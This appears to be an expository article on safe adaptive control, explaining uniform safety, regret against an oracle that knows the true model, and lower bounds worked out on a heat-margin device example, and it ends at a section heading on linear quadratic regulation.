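# Safe adaptive control measured against an oracle that knows the true model

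## The safety requirement, the safe oracle and regret

Adaptive control is the branch of control theory for systems whose behaviour is partly unknown when the controller starts work. An autopilot may have to fly an aircraft whose load changes from one flight to the next, and a heating controller may start with only a rough estimate of how fast a building loses heat. An adaptive controller estimates such quantities from data collected while it runs, and adjusts its actions as the estimates improve. Safe adaptive control also requires temperatures, pressures, positions or stresses to stay within their limits, even while the controller is still learning.

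The safety requirement limits what a controller can learn because a controller learns by acting. Pressurizing a pipe tests its strength, for example, but the pressures that would reveal its strength fastest are often ones that would burst a weak pipe. In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum developed dual control, a general theory of systems in which each action both steers the system and serves as an experiment on it. He showed that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision to the first, gives the best compromise in principle between steering and experimenting. In practice the computation is often far too large, so engineers use approximate designs and need a standard for judging them.

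One demanding standard for a learning controller is the safe oracle, a hypothetical controller that knows the true system from the start and has to be safe only on that system. Regret is how much worse the learner performs than this oracle. The learner must be safe on every system that seemed possible at the outset, but its regret is measured only on the true system. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) gives the safety requirement and regret a general mathematical form, and the definitions below follow it in slightly simpler notation.

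### What the learner must guarantee

The designer begins with a model class Θ, the set of models that are plausible before any data arrive. Each model θ in the class fixes how the system moves and what the sensors show. In round t the system is in a state x(t), the controller chooses an action u(t), and then

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t+1); θ) and z(t) = h(x(t), u(t), v(t); θ),

where z(t) is the reading that reaches the controller, and w and v are random disturbances. One θ in the class is true, and the controller never observes it directly. A policy π is a rule that chooses each action from the earlier readings and actions, if need be with the help of a random draw. The run lasts T rounds, and T is the horizon.

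For example, a pump might feed a pipe of unknown strength. The model class has two members, a weak pipe and a sound one. A strain gauge gives noisy readings whose average differs slightly between the two, even at low pressure.

A run is safe if every limit holds throughout, up to and including the state that the last action brings about. The limits apply to the physical system whether or not a sensor shows the quantity in question, so a controller can break one without any sign of it in the data. Hard safety forbids all violations. Chance safety tolerates a violation with probability at most η, the risk level:

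P(some limit fails during the run, under policy π and model θ) ≤ η.

Hard safety is the case η = 0. The probability covers the whole trajectory, so the requirement is much stricter than the same risk level applied to each round. A one per cent risk in each of 1,000 independent rounds would make a violation almost certain. In most of Saligrama's examples, the risk level shrinks with the horizon, typically as 1/T², which is one in a million for T = 1,000. At that risk level, if earnings per round are capped, the rare runs that break a limit add almost nothing to expected earnings, so a policy cannot improve its score by risking violations.

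Now write S(θ) for the set of policies that meet the chosen safety condition under model θ. Since the learner does not know which θ is true, its policy has to belong to all of these sets at once:

S(Θ) = ⋂ S(θ), taken over every θ in Θ.

This requirement, called uniform safety, is stricter than a guarantee on average. Suppose one pipe in a thousand is weak and the owner will accept a one per cent chance of a burst. Applying full pressure from the first minute meets that limit on average, although it bursts every weak pipe. It fails the uniform test because the limit must also hold for weak pipes on their own, however rare they are. The definition does not use prior probabilities, so it is convenient when no good ones are available, but it wastes information when they are.

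A uniformly safe policy can behave differently on sound and weak pipes. It may keep the pressure low until the gauge gives a record that a weak pipe would produce less than once in a million runs, and then raise the pressure. The pump will eventually run at full pressure on a sound pipe, but almost never on a weak one. The same rule applies to both pipes, and the designer certified it before the pump started, so the certificate already covers the decision to raise the pressure. A robust controller, in the sense used here, does not use the gauge and always keeps the pressure low.

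One could instead penalize violations heavily and let the controller trade them off against output. Keeping safety separate from output has a precedent in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950), the founding work of statistical decision theory. Wald allowed for a fixed ceiling on the probability of one type of error when the possible errors differ completely in kind, and his example was loss of life versus economic loss. A cap on the total amount of violation over a run is a weaker guarantee than chance safety, because a learner can use some of the allowed violation to find out where a limit lies.

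### The oracle's value and the learner's shortfall

Let J(π; θ) be the expected total reward of policy π when θ is the true model. The value of the safe oracle is

J\*(θ) = max J(π; θ) over all π in S(θ),

or the least upper bound if no single policy attains it. The regret of the learner's policy is

R(π; θ) = J\*(θ) − J(π; θ).

When the problem is stated in costs, regret is the learner's cost minus the oracle's. The oracle knows the true model but cannot foresee the disturbances, and it works under the same limits and the same risk level as the learner. Unlike the learner, it does not have to be safe under models that are false.

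Regret cannot be negative, and the proof takes two lines:

1. An intersection lies inside each of the sets that form it, so a policy in S(Θ) also belongs to S(θ).
2. J\*(θ) is the largest value that any policy in S(θ) attains, so J(π; θ) ≤ J\*(θ), and R(π; θ) ≥ 0.

The argument depends on the oracle being able to choose any policy that is safe under the true model. Many analyses use a weaker comparator, such as the best controller of some simple form, which a learner can outperform.

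To grade a policy on the whole class, one takes its largest regret over the models. The best grade open to any learner is therefore

min over π in S(Θ) of the max over θ in Θ of R(π; θ).

How minimax regret grows with the horizon T usually matters more than its size at any one T. If it grows in proportion to T, every learner loses at least some fixed amount per round, on average, under some model in the class, however long the run. If it grows more slowly than T, some learner can bring the average loss per round down towards zero under every model in the class. Saligrama cautions that if knowing the model is worth only about √T over the entire run, a controller that learns nothing will also have a vanishing average loss. The average is then little use for judging a learner, and a better test is whether the learner can close most of the √T gap.

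### Why not maximise the worst case?

An older and simpler way to grade a policy under uncertainty is by its value under the least favourable model. The max-min value is the largest such value that a uniformly safe policy can guarantee. Wald proposed the rule in terms of losses, as minimising the largest expected loss, and thought the result reasonable, in general, when no prior distribution over the possibilities exists or the experimenter does not know it. The safe learner is in exactly this position, so justifying the use of an oracle requires showing what the simpler rule leaves out.

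Put some invented figures on the pump, rounding away the tiny effect of the risk allowance.

| Controller | Value, weak pipe | Value, sound pipe | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: low pressure throughout | 40 | 40 | 40 | 960 |
| Adaptive: low pressure until the evidence suffices | 40 | 800 | 40 | 200 |
| Safe oracle | 40 | 1,000 | | |

No uniformly safe policy can earn more than 40 on the weak pipe, because even the oracle earns only 40 there. The max-min value is therefore 40. Both controllers attain it, so they tie on this measure, but their largest regrets are 960 and 200.

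Wald's theory can break the tie through admissibility, which favours the adaptive controller because it is at least as good on both pipes and better on one. This no longer works if adaptation reduces earnings on the weak pipe even slightly. Suppose the adaptive controller earns 39 there instead of 40, perhaps because it occasionally runs a diagnostic. Under max-min, the cautious controller is then strictly better, even though it earns only 1 more on a weak pipe and 760 less on a sound one. The largest regrets are still 960 for the cautious controller and 200 for the adaptive one.

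The statistician Leonard Savage had made the same complaint in the early 1950s. His example, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954), is a person about to climb a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder loses 1 unit of utility whether or not it is defective. Using it loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. The max-min choice is to replace it. Now suppose the person can test the ladder for free, and the test is right nine times in ten whether the ladder is defective or sound. If the ladder is defective, a person who follows the test loses 1.9 on average, while one who always replaces the ladder loses 1. The max-min choice is therefore still to replace the ladder and ignore the test. Savage found it absurd that free and relevant evidence should have no influence on the choice.

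Savage's remedy was to measure each choice, in each state of the world, by how far it falls short of what a person who knew that state could have earned. Buying a new ladder then has a loss of 0 if the old one is defective and 2 if it is sound. Following the test has losses of 0.9 and 0.2 in the same two states. The test reduces the largest loss from 2 to 0.9, so it is worth having under this rule. Savage called the quantity "loss" because he found "regret", the word others preferred, too charged with emotion, but "regret" became the standard term. He also claimed little credit for the idea. In the problems that Wald regarded as typical, an informed person loses nothing in any state, and the two rules coincide.

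Another of the cases that Savage discusses, taken from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, shows where max-min goes wrong. Someone watches n tosses of a coin whose probability of heads, p, is unknown, and then names a number q between 0 and 1. The fine is (1 − q)² if the next toss is heads and q² if it is tails, which comes to an expected fine of

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The person cannot affect the second term. It is largest for a fair coin, where it equals 1/4, and to keep the worst expected fine down to 1/4 the person must name q = 1/2 whatever the tosses have shown, even after 9,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. Subtracting this term leaves only (q − p)². The rule that minimises the largest expected value of (q − p)² does use the tosses, and its expected loss is 1/(4(1 + √n)²) for every p. The fair coin corresponds to the weak pipe, where conditions are so poor that even full knowledge would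 not help. Max-min chooses what to do in every case based on that one.

As Saligrama points out, a max-min policy may well learn and adapt, and the class of uniformly safe policies does not depend on the criterion. But learning often does not improve a policy's score under the max-min criterion.

### What safety costs and what the learner costs

A regret of 200 on the sound pipe does not reveal whether the designer did a poor job. To find out, let V(θ) be the highest value that any uniformly safe policy attains under θ, that is, the maximum of J(π; θ) over π in S(Θ). Then

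R(π; θ) = [J\*(θ) − V(θ)] + [V(θ) − J(π; θ)].

The first bracket is the loss under θ caused by requiring uniform safety. Even a policy designed only to maximize earnings under θ would incur it, because the policy must also remain safe under every other model in the class and may have to collect evidence before it can leave the cautious regime. The second bracket is the loss caused by this particular learner's choices. If the best uniformly safe policy for the sound pipe earns 900, the adaptive controller's regret of 200 splits into 100 and 100, and the cautious controller's regret of 960 splits into 100 and 860. A better algorithm could recover the 860, but no algorithm could recover the first 100, though a better gauge might reduce it.

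Savage's loss corresponds only to the second bracket. In his problems, the informed person and the uninformed one choose from the same list of acts and differ only in what they know. The safe oracle knows more than the learner and also has more policies to choose from, since it may use policies that would be dangerous if some other model were true. This difference matters in control because, if the first bracket grows in proportion to T, no improvement to the learning rule will bring the average regret to zero.

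The designer cannot always avoid the second bracket, because a single policy has to serve every model in the class and the policy that does best under one may do badly under another. For example, a fault-finder with a single movable sensor can examine any one component closely, but not all of them at once. The worst-case regret is thus at least the largest first bracket, and it can be larger.

### Objections to the oracle

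An obvious objection to measuring a learner against the oracle is that the comparison is unfair. The oracle starts out knowing the true model, which is the one thing the learner doesn't know, and in some systems no learner will ever match it.

The reply is that the standard measures a shortage, and the size of the shortage is useful to know. An engineer who learns that every uniformly safe policy has regret proportional to T can stop tuning the estimator and consider another sensor, a larger safety margin, or a narrower model class. A weaker comparator can hide the problem. For example, the cautious controller has no regret when measured against itself, whether the pipe is sound or weak. The complaint still has force when the first bracket is large and nobody can change the hardware. In such a plant, the total regret is mostly a constant that any two learning rules share, so the second bracket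 is the relevant figure for choosing between them. Some systems need a different standard, such as the largest excursion in the worst case.

Herman Chernoff published a subtler objection in 1954. Adding an option can change how the existing options rank by largest regret, even if nobody chooses the new one. Savage, who reports the objection, compares this to a customer who tells the butcher he will take a duck instead of a chicken because there are geese.

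Safe control is exposed to the problem in an unusual way, because the oracle's best policy is often one that the learner may not use. Suppose that just two policies, A and B, are safe under both of two models. Under the first model A earns 10 and B earns 6; under the second A earns 4 and B earns 9. Take the better of the two as the comparator under each model. Then A has regrets of 0 and 5, B has regrets of 4 and 0, and B has the smaller maximum. Now let there be a policy C that earns 13 under the first model and is unsafe under the second. The learner cannot adopt C, but the safe oracle for the first model can. The regrets of A become 3 and 5 and those of B become 7 and 0, so A is now ahead. (Tossing a coin to decide between A and B would complicate the sums without removing the effect.)

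Savage accepted that this happens but denied that it was fatal to the rule. He knew of nobody who claimed that the rule picks the best act. It was a rule of thumb for situations in which people cannot say what "best" means, because they have no probabilities they trust or only vague ones. A rule that ranked all acts consistently and respected the principle that an act which is better in every case is better overall would in effect bring personal probabilities back in. Max-min gives a consistent ranking, but by Savage's account it violates that principle. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight properties that a rational criterion should have and notes that none of the criteria in common use has all eight. An iterated form of minimax regret has them under certain conditions on the decision problem, and Nordbrock gave examples to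 show that these conditions are necessary. By the second edition of his book, Savage had become more sceptical of minimax rules and counted them among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

In safe control, adding a new candidate to a shortlist of learning algorithms does not change any existing regret, because the oracle's value depends on the physical system, the limits and the risk level. Changing the comparator, however, can reverse a ranking, as the example with C shows. A claim about regret is therefore incomplete without the comparator. Results about how regret grows are also more robust than rankings of policies with nearly equal regret. If every uniformly safe policy has a regret proportional to T, that conclusion does not depend on which policy ranks first.

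The largest regret is a coarse summary. Savage discusses an example, which he credits to Herman Rubin, of estimating an unknown proportion from 100,000 observations. The minimax rule, which has the smallest maximum loss, improves on the ordinary sample average by less than one per cent when the proportion is exactly one half, and does worse once the proportion is more than about 0.04 away from one half. Savage accepted this as a valid objection to the minimax rule, and it is a good reason to look at regret model by model wherever the analysis allows.

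### Terms from control and information theory

Much of the theory of learning controllers concerns the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. The state follows a linear equation, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), and the goal is to minimize the sum over time of quadratic penalties on the state and the action. When A and B are known and there are no limits on the state or the action, the best action is a fixed linear function of the current state. Constrained LQR adds such limits.

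Certainty equivalence means acting as if the current best estimate of the model were true. In unconstrained LQR it can learn efficiently. At a safety limit it is dangerous, because an estimate that errs equally often in both directions is too optimistic about half the time. More data make the typical overshoot smaller but no less frequent, so a safe controller has to keep a margin on the cautious side of its estimate.

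Persistent excitation means that the system's motion keeps providing information about the unknown parameters. Disturbances may provide this excitation, or the controller may add small deliberate variations to its actions. For example, an operator who runs a pump at one steady pressure may learn how the pipe behaves at that pressure but not how it responds to a change.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much evidence a reading carries, on average, for one model against another. For models that assign the probability densities p and q to a reading, it is the expected value of log(p/q) when p is correct. If both are Gaussian with variance σ² and their means are m₁ and m₂, it equals

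(m₁ − m₂)² / (2σ²).

With natural logarithms, evidence is measured in nats. If the average strain readings of the two pipes differ by half a standard deviation of the noise, each reading provides 0.125 nats, and these amounts add up when the readings are independent. An error probability of one in a million requires evidence on the order of log(1,000,000), which is about 14 nats, or roughly 110 readings.

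The pump may not be able to take those 110 readings at a pressure that a weak pipe would survive. Many analyses assume persistent excitation under safe operation, then work out how fast regret grows. Saligrama asks whether the safety limits allow such an informative experiment, because the controller needs the evidence before commitment, the first action after which no safe continuation remains under some alternative model.

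## A device with a limited heat margin: when the gap to the oracle cannot close

Saligrama's simplest example of a system that withholds this evidence is a device that can absorb only a limited amount of heat. In each round t the controller picks a command u(t) between 0 and a cap U, and earns a reward equal to the command. A healthy device stays cool at any command. A worn device heats up with the square of the command, and the heat stays in. Let θ be the wear and d(t) the heat margin, meaning the amount of heat the device can still absorb. Then

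d(t+1) = d(t) − θu(t)²,

and the safety limit is d(t) ≥ 0. Each command also produces a noisy reading,

y(t) = θu(t) + ξ(t),

where the noise ξ(t) is Gaussian with variance σ². One can picture θ as unwanted electrical resistance: a current u passing through it gives off heat in proportion to θu² and causes a voltage drop of θu.

The controller has no sensor for the margin, but it can calculate what the margin would be now for any given wear, using the known starting margin d₀ and its own past commands.

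In the worked example, the starting margin is 2, the wear is either 0 or 1, the noise has variance 1 and the largest command is 1. The run lasts T = 1,000 rounds, and the risk level η is 1/T², or one in a million. On a healthy device, the safe oracle gives the full command every round and earns 1,000. On a worn device, the squares of the commands can sum to at most 2. Under that limit, the commands have the largest total when they are all equal, so the best plan is a constant command of about 0.045, which earns √2,000, or about 44.7. A cautious policy follows that plan on every device, so its regret on a healthy one is about 955.

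### Why the last reading comes too late

Suppose the controller gives the full command in rounds 1 and 2. If the device is worn, its margin is now zero, and any further command above zero will overheat it. The third command is therefore the commitment. In general, the controller commits in the first round in which the running sum of its squared commands exceeds d₀/θ. A policy that keeps to 0.045 never commits.

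In this device, commitment and overheating happen at the same moment. In other systems, commitment can come long before failure. For example, a car that approaches a wall too fast for its weak brakes is committed to a crash well before it reaches the wall.

The controller has to choose the third command before it sees the reading that command will produce. That reading may carry a lot of evidence, but by the time it arrives a worn device has already overheated. At full command, each reading provides 0.5 nats of evidence for telling a healthy device from a worn one. A healthy device run at full command for 1,000 rounds therefore produces a log with 500 nats, which would leave no doubt that the device was healthy. But only the first two readings, worth 1 nat together, arrive before the controller has to choose the third command.

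Saligrama therefore ends the record at commitment. The stopped record contains all earlier commands and readings and the choice of the committing command, but not the reading that follows it. Including that choice adds no evidence about whether the device is healthy or worn, because the policy applies the same rule to both and so, given the same past, makes each choice with the same probability.

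Precommitment information, written I below, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the healthy and the worn distributions of this stopped record, maximized over all policies that are safe for both devices. A chain rule makes this maximum easier to compute, even though a policy can adjust its commands to what it has seen. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, prove the rule for bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown reward distributions. The divergence of the whole record is the sum, over the options, of the expected number of times the player picks each one multiplied by the divergence of a single reward from it. They note that the same holds when the record ends at a time that depends on the data, as it does here.

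For the heat-margin device the chain rule gives

I = largest possible expected value of the sum, over rounds before commitment, of θ²u(t)²/(2σ²),

with the expectation taken on a healthy device. Each term is the heat that the command would produce in a worn device, θu(t)², times the constant θ/(2σ²). Evidence therefore has a fixed price in heat. With wear and noise both equal to 1, one unit of margin buys half a nat, and the margin of 2 buys 1 nat. The controller can spend it on two full commands or spread it over a thousand small ones, and the total is the same. Reacting to the readings or drawing commands at random does not increase it either.

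The timing of the commands does affect the reward. A controller that issues two full commands gathers the nat of evidence by the end of round 2, but if it still can't rule out wear, it must stop altogether with a reward of 2. Spreading the commands evenly earns it 44.7, but it doesn't have all the evidence until the run ends.

The 1 nat of information from the device's two safe readings is far too little for a reliable test. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) compares two classical tests between Gaussian alternatives with known means. Wald's sequential test stops as soon as the evidence suffices. It needs about 2σ²/Δ² · log(1/δ) readings on average to keep both error probabilities below δ, where Δ is the difference between the means. A test that fixes the number of readings in advance needs about four times as many.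 At full command Δ equals 1, so an error probability of one in a million requires about 28 readings with the sequential test and 111 with the fixed one.

### The binary lower bound

Saligrama's theorem turns this shortage into a lower bound on regret. It compares two models, a true one (here the healthy device) and an alternative under which the true model's best policy would be unsafe (here the worn device). Besides I, it needs two quantities:

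- The commitment allowance α is the highest probability with which any uniformly safe policy can commit under the alternative.
- The regret cost of not committing is a function C(p). It gives the lowest regret, under the true model, of any uniformly safe policy that stays uncommitted with probability at least p.

To compare probabilities of a single yes-or-no event, let

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

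which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between an event of probability p and one of probability q. Let p\* be the smallest p between 0 and 1 − α for which D(p, 1 − α) ≤ I. The theorem states that every uniformly safe policy has

regret under the true model ≥ C(p\*).

A weaker but more convenient version replaces p\* by ½e^(−I) − α. If every safe run without commitment earns at least G less than the oracle, the regret is then at least

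G · (½e^(−I) − α) − ζ,

where ζ is a small correction for the rare runs in which the true model itself breaks a limit. With rewards capped at U per round it is at most UTη, which is 0.001 in the example.

The proof uses the probability that the controller never commits. Let p be this probability on a healthy device and q the probability on a worn one, under the same policy.

1. **Commitment is rare on a worn device.** Committing overheats it, and a uniformly safe policy overheats a worn device with probability at most η. So 1 − q ≤ η, and the commitment allowance is at most one in a million.

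2. **It cannot be very much more common on a healthy device.** Anyone holding the stopped record can tell whether the controller committed. By the data-processing inequality, which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, take as their starting point, transforming data can only reduce the ability to distinguish two distributions. Reducing the whole record to one yes or no is such a transformation, so D(p, q) ≤ I.

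3. **This puts a floor under p.** The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, in a form that *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists among its standard tools, limits how far apart two distributions can put the probability of any event. The difference is at most 1 − ½e^(−KL), where KL is their divergence. Hence q − p ≤ 1 − ½e^(−I). Since q is at least 1 − η, it follows that p ≥ ½e^(−I) − η.

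4. **Staying uncommitted costs reward.** A run without commitment earns at most 44.7, because the squares of its commands add up to at most 2. No run earns more than 1,000. Expected earnings on a healthy device are therefore at most 1,000 − 955.3p, and regret is at least 955.3p.

With I = 1, half of e^(−1) is 0.184, and every uniformly safe policy has regret of at least about 176 on a healthy device.

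Little of this depends on heat or Gaussian noise. The theorem also covers nonlinear systems, systems with memory and partially observed systems, as long as the analyst can define commitment in terms of the information available to the controller when it acts. The safety guarantee can also take other forms, because it enters the theorem only through α. One example is a limit c on conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over a given share of the worst runs. If losses are never negative and commitment causes a loss of at least m under the alternative, then the probability of commitment is at most c/m. The theorem does not apply to a budget for the total amount of violation, because such a budget need not keep commitment rare.

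### How much of the gap is lost

The true loss is much larger than 176 because step 3 uses the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which holds for every event and doesn't use the fact that commitment is rare on a worn device. Pinsker's inequality, the other standard tool, has the same weakness. Its limit on the difference in probability, √(KL/2), is somewhat better at 1 nat but useless from 2 nats upwards.

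A short inequality from Gerchinovitz and colleagues does use the rarity. Applied to the device, it gives

probability of commitment on a healthy device ≤ (I + log 2)/log(1/η).

The numerator is 1.69 and the denominator is 13.8, the number of nats needed for a reliable commitment at this risk level, so the controller commits on at most 12 per cent of healthy devices. If I is much smaller than log(1/η), commitments must be rare on healthy devices too.

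When the readings are Gaussian, we can calculate exactly how well the best test performs. For a given rate of false clearances, this test compares the likelihood of the readings under the two models. Its performance depends only on the sum of the squared commands, so reordering the commands doesn't help. With 1 nat of evidence and false clearances limited to one in a million, it clears about 4 healthy devices in 10,000.

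| Method | Lowest chance of staying uncommitted, healthy device | Regret is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Bretagnolle-Huber inequality | 0.184 | 176 |
| Pinsker's inequality | 0.293 | 280 |
| Inequality from Gerchinovitz and colleagues | 0.877 | 838 |
| Exact form of the binary bound | 0.905 | 864 |
| Best test for Gaussian readings | 0.9996 | 955 |

The cautious policy uses no readings, and its regret is within about half a unit of the lowest that any uniformly safe policy can achieve. In the earlier split of regret, almost all of the 955 comes from requiring uniform safety, and better estimation could remove almost none of it.

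The gap to the oracle remains even at a less extreme risk level. If the owner accepts a one per cent chance of overheating a worn device, a reliable commitment takes about 4.6 nats of information, but the device still supplies only 1. The best test clears 18 per cent of healthy devices, so regret is still at least about 780.

Designers can also use the inequality to find the starting heat margin a device needs for a target regret. To reduce regret to 100, the controller must commit on roughly nine in ten healthy devices, which takes between 11 and 12 nats of information. At half a nat per unit of heat, the device would need a starting margin of about 23 instead of 2.

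### Longer runs

Garivier and colleagues show that in ordinary bandit problems, regret grows almost in proportion to time at first, while the player has too little evidence to tell the options apart. Its growth then slows to logarithmic, because every further choice adds evidence. The heat-margin device never leaves the first phase, because the available evidence reaches 1 nat once the run is two rounds long and stays there however long the run continues.

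A longer run makes matters slightly worse. At a risk level of 1/T², a learner needs 2 log T nats of evidence to commit, which rises from 13.8 at 1,000 rounds to 27.6 at a million. The chance that it commits on a healthy device is then at most about 6 per cent. The cautious policy earns only √(2T), or about 1,400 over a million rounds, while the oracle earns a million. Regret grows in proportion to T, and the share of the gap that every safe learner loses approaches 100 per cent.

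This linear growth depends on the healthy device producing no heat. If the better of the two devices instead has a wear of 0.25, its oracle also has a heat budget. The squares of the oracle's commands can add up to at most 8, so it earns √8,000, or 89.4, over 1,000 rounds. The gap to the cautious policy is now 44.7, and it grows only with √T. Precommitment information is 0.56 nats, and the sharper inequality gives a regret of at least about 41. The learner again loses nearly all the value of knowing the model, but its loss per round approaches zero as the run gets longer, as it does for a controller that learns nothing.

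When wear is very light, the growth rate of the gap depends on the time scale. A device with a wear of 0.002 can run at full command for 1,000 rounds before it uses up a margin of 2. Over that period, its oracle earns as much as a perfect device's oracle. The growth of the gap slows to √T only over much longer runs.

### Many possible levels of wear

A model class with only two members can make safe learning look easier than it is. Suppose the device is either healthy or badly worn (θ = 20). The safe budget for the squares of the commands is now only 0.1, but wear this severe is easy to detect. A single command of 0.316 uses the whole budget and yields 20 nats, because the average readings of the two devices differ by more than six standard deviations. At a risk of one in a million, the best test clears about 94 per cent of healthy devices after that reading. The explicit bound is not useful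 for this pair.

If the wear θ can instead be anything between 0 and 20, a reading near zero still rules out θ = 20 but is only weak evidence against θ = 1, and full command would overheat a device with that wear. With the margin and noise of the example, the evidence available against a wear of θ is exactly θ nats. The controller therefore cannot collect the required 13.8 nats against any wear below about 14.

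A policy that is safe for the whole class is safe for every pair in it, so the binary bound applies to each alternative, and we can use whichever gives the largest bound. Lighter wear is harder to detect, but it also leaves a larger safe budget, so an uncommitted run can earn more. For a healthy device and 1,000 rounds, the explicit bound is strongest at a wear of about 0.09, where it shows that regret is at least 389 instead of 176. As the horizon T grows, the wear that gives the strongest bound shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), and the bound approaches half of what the oracle earns. The limit is half only because of the factor ½ in the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality.

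### Letting the device cool

Saligrama next lets the device recover some of its margin in each round:

d(t+1) = min{d_max, d(t) + b − θu(t)²}.

Here b is the rate of replenishment and d_max the largest margin the device can hold, which is 2 in the example. A controller that wants to remain safe on a worn device can now spend the original margin plus whatever has come back. After t rounds it can have collected up to

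1 + (b/2)t nats,

provided that the cap on the command does not intervene. At b = 0.1 this is 1 + 0.05t, which reaches the required 13.8 nats after about 256 rounds.

A controller can start by using only commands that a worn device would survive. After each reading, it updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the readings so far under the healthy model divided by their probability under the worn model. When the ratio reaches one million, the controller switches permanently to full command.

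The rule is safe even though the controller checks the ratio after every reading and can stop at a favourable moment. On a worn device the ratio starts at 1 and is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it exceeds a million at any one fixed time is at most one in a million. Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes as a time-uniform generalization of Markov's, extends this limit to the whole run. The probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/η is therefore at most η, so a controller on a worn device switches wrongly with probability at most one in a million.

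Waiting loses a moderate amount of reward. In the first 256 rounds the controller can earn about 84 while keeping a worn device safe, and after that it earns 1 per round. On a healthy device the total is roughly 830 over the whole run, compared with about 320 for a controller that stays cautious throughout. The wait is about 40 log T − 20 rounds, so it grows slowly with the horizon T. A run of a million rounds, a thousand times longer, needs a wait of only 533 rounds. Regret grows logarithmically with T, whereas without replenishment it grew linearly.

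Any fixed positive b eventually has this effect, but a small b can take longer than the run lasts. At b = 0.01, the evidence would take about 2,560 rounds to reach 13.8 nats, so the obstruction still applies to a run of 1,000 rounds.

### Measuring the margin directly

A change of sensor works without any cooling. The original sensor responds to the present command, and when the command is zero it returns pure noise. Replace it with one that measures the remaining margin:

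y(t) = d(t) + ξ(t).

If the controller gives one full command and then stops, the margin of a worn device falls from 2 to 1, while a healthy device's stays at 2. The difference is permanent, and the controller can keep measuring it at a command of zero, without further heating. Each measurement provides 0.5 nats of evidence, so the controller needs about 28 of them before it can commit. It loses about 28 units of reward while it waits, and then runs at full command.

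The evidence per reading grows with the square of the difference in margin. Two full commands would use up the whole margin of a worn device and separate the two levels by 2. This would raise the evidence to 2 nats per reading and shorten the wait to about seven rounds.

The device, the safety limit and the first command can be the same in both cases, so knowing how a system moves is not enough to tell whether safe learning is possible. The two remedies can also interfere with each other. If a worn device cools back to its full margin while the controller waits, the difference disappears, and the controller learns nothing from measuring the margin until it heats the device again.

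### Checking a larger system by computer

One can calculate the precommitment information by hand for the heat-margin device. With several commands and several limits, the calculation becomes an experiment design problem of finding the action sequence that best separates the two models among those that are safe under both. Saligrama treats a class of systems where the readings are a linear function of past actions plus Gaussian noise, and the actions alone determine whether the controller is still uncommitted. In this class, reacting to the readings does not increase the maximum precommitment information, so the search need only cover fixed schedules.

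Stack all the actions of a run into one vector **u**. The evidence is then **u**ᵀM**u**/(2σ²), where the matrix M describes how strongly the two models' readings differ. Suppose that every schedule which avoids commitment satisfies limits of the form **u**ᵀQⱼ**u** ≤ bⱼ, where each Qⱼ is a matrix that gives no schedule a negative cost. Maximizing the evidence under such limits is difficult in general, but an upper bound is easy to verify. If someone can find weights λⱼ ≥ 0 such that

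**u**ᵀM**u** ≤ Σ λⱼ **u**ᵀQⱼ**u** for every vector **u**,

then no safe schedule can yield more than Σ λⱼbⱼ/(2σ²) nats, since each term on the right is at most λⱼbⱼ. The search for the best weights is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard software can solve.

In the example, M and the single matrix Q are both the identity matrix and b₁ is 2. The weight λ₁ = 1 satisfies the condition and gives 2/2 = 1 nat, which is the exact answer. The same weight works for runs of any length. This matters for conclusions about long-run regret because a computation for one horizon limits the evidence only at that horizon. To prove a limit that holds at every horizon, the designer needs valid weights for each one, with totals that stay below a common bound.

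With a single limit, the largest amount of evidence is the safety budget multiplied by the most evidence any schedule yields per unit of budget used. If an informative schedule uses none of that budget, the evidence is unlimited. The certificate can show that the evidence is limited, but a computed bound that grows with the horizon does not prove that the real evidence grows, because the quadratic limits may admit unsafe schedules and the weights may leave slack.

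### Open cases

A learner may fail to match the oracle even with ample precommitment information. This information is measured as a maximum over policies, taken separately for each pair of models, and the policy that best excludes one alternative may gather nothing about another. A technician with one test instrument may have time to check any single part of a machine before a deadline, but not all the parts. A controller may also identify the true model but be unable to act on it, because the system has meanwhile drifted to a state with no safe route to the better mode of operation. Saligrama proves recovery for one kind of system, in which the controller can repeat a safe and informative experiment any number of times, such as braking a vehicle to find out how well its brakes work.

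Saligrama leaves unresolved the general case in which evidence grows without limit but ever more slowly. The inequality from Gerchinovitz and colleagues settles part of it. Suppose replenishment fades so that the device recovers 1/t in round t. The available evidence then grows roughly as ½ log T, while committing at a risk of 1/T² takes 2 log T. On a long run, the probability of committing on a healthy device is therefore at most about one quarter, so regret remains proportional to T even though the evidence has no ceiling.

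If the replenishment fades more slowly, so that the total recovered by round t is √t, the evidence exceeds 2 log T early in a long run. Waiting for the likelihood ratio to reach 1/η then still works for this device, but takes longer. It works because a single experiment distinguishes the two models and the controller can move to full command at any time. No general theorem yet covers slowly growing evidence in systems without these two advantages.

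## Linear regulation under random disturbances: from T^(2/3) to square-root regret

Every informative command to the heat-margin device uses up some of a fixed margin, so the controller can gather only limited evidence. Many systems do not have this problem. Wind keeps pushing a hovering drone off position, for example, and the controller learns a little more about how the drone responds from each correction. The usual model for such tasks is the linear quadratic regulator with unknown matrices A and B. When its state and actions must stay within limits, researchers have reduced regret from order T^(2/3) to order √T, but with a weaker safety guarantee.

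### Regret when there are no limits

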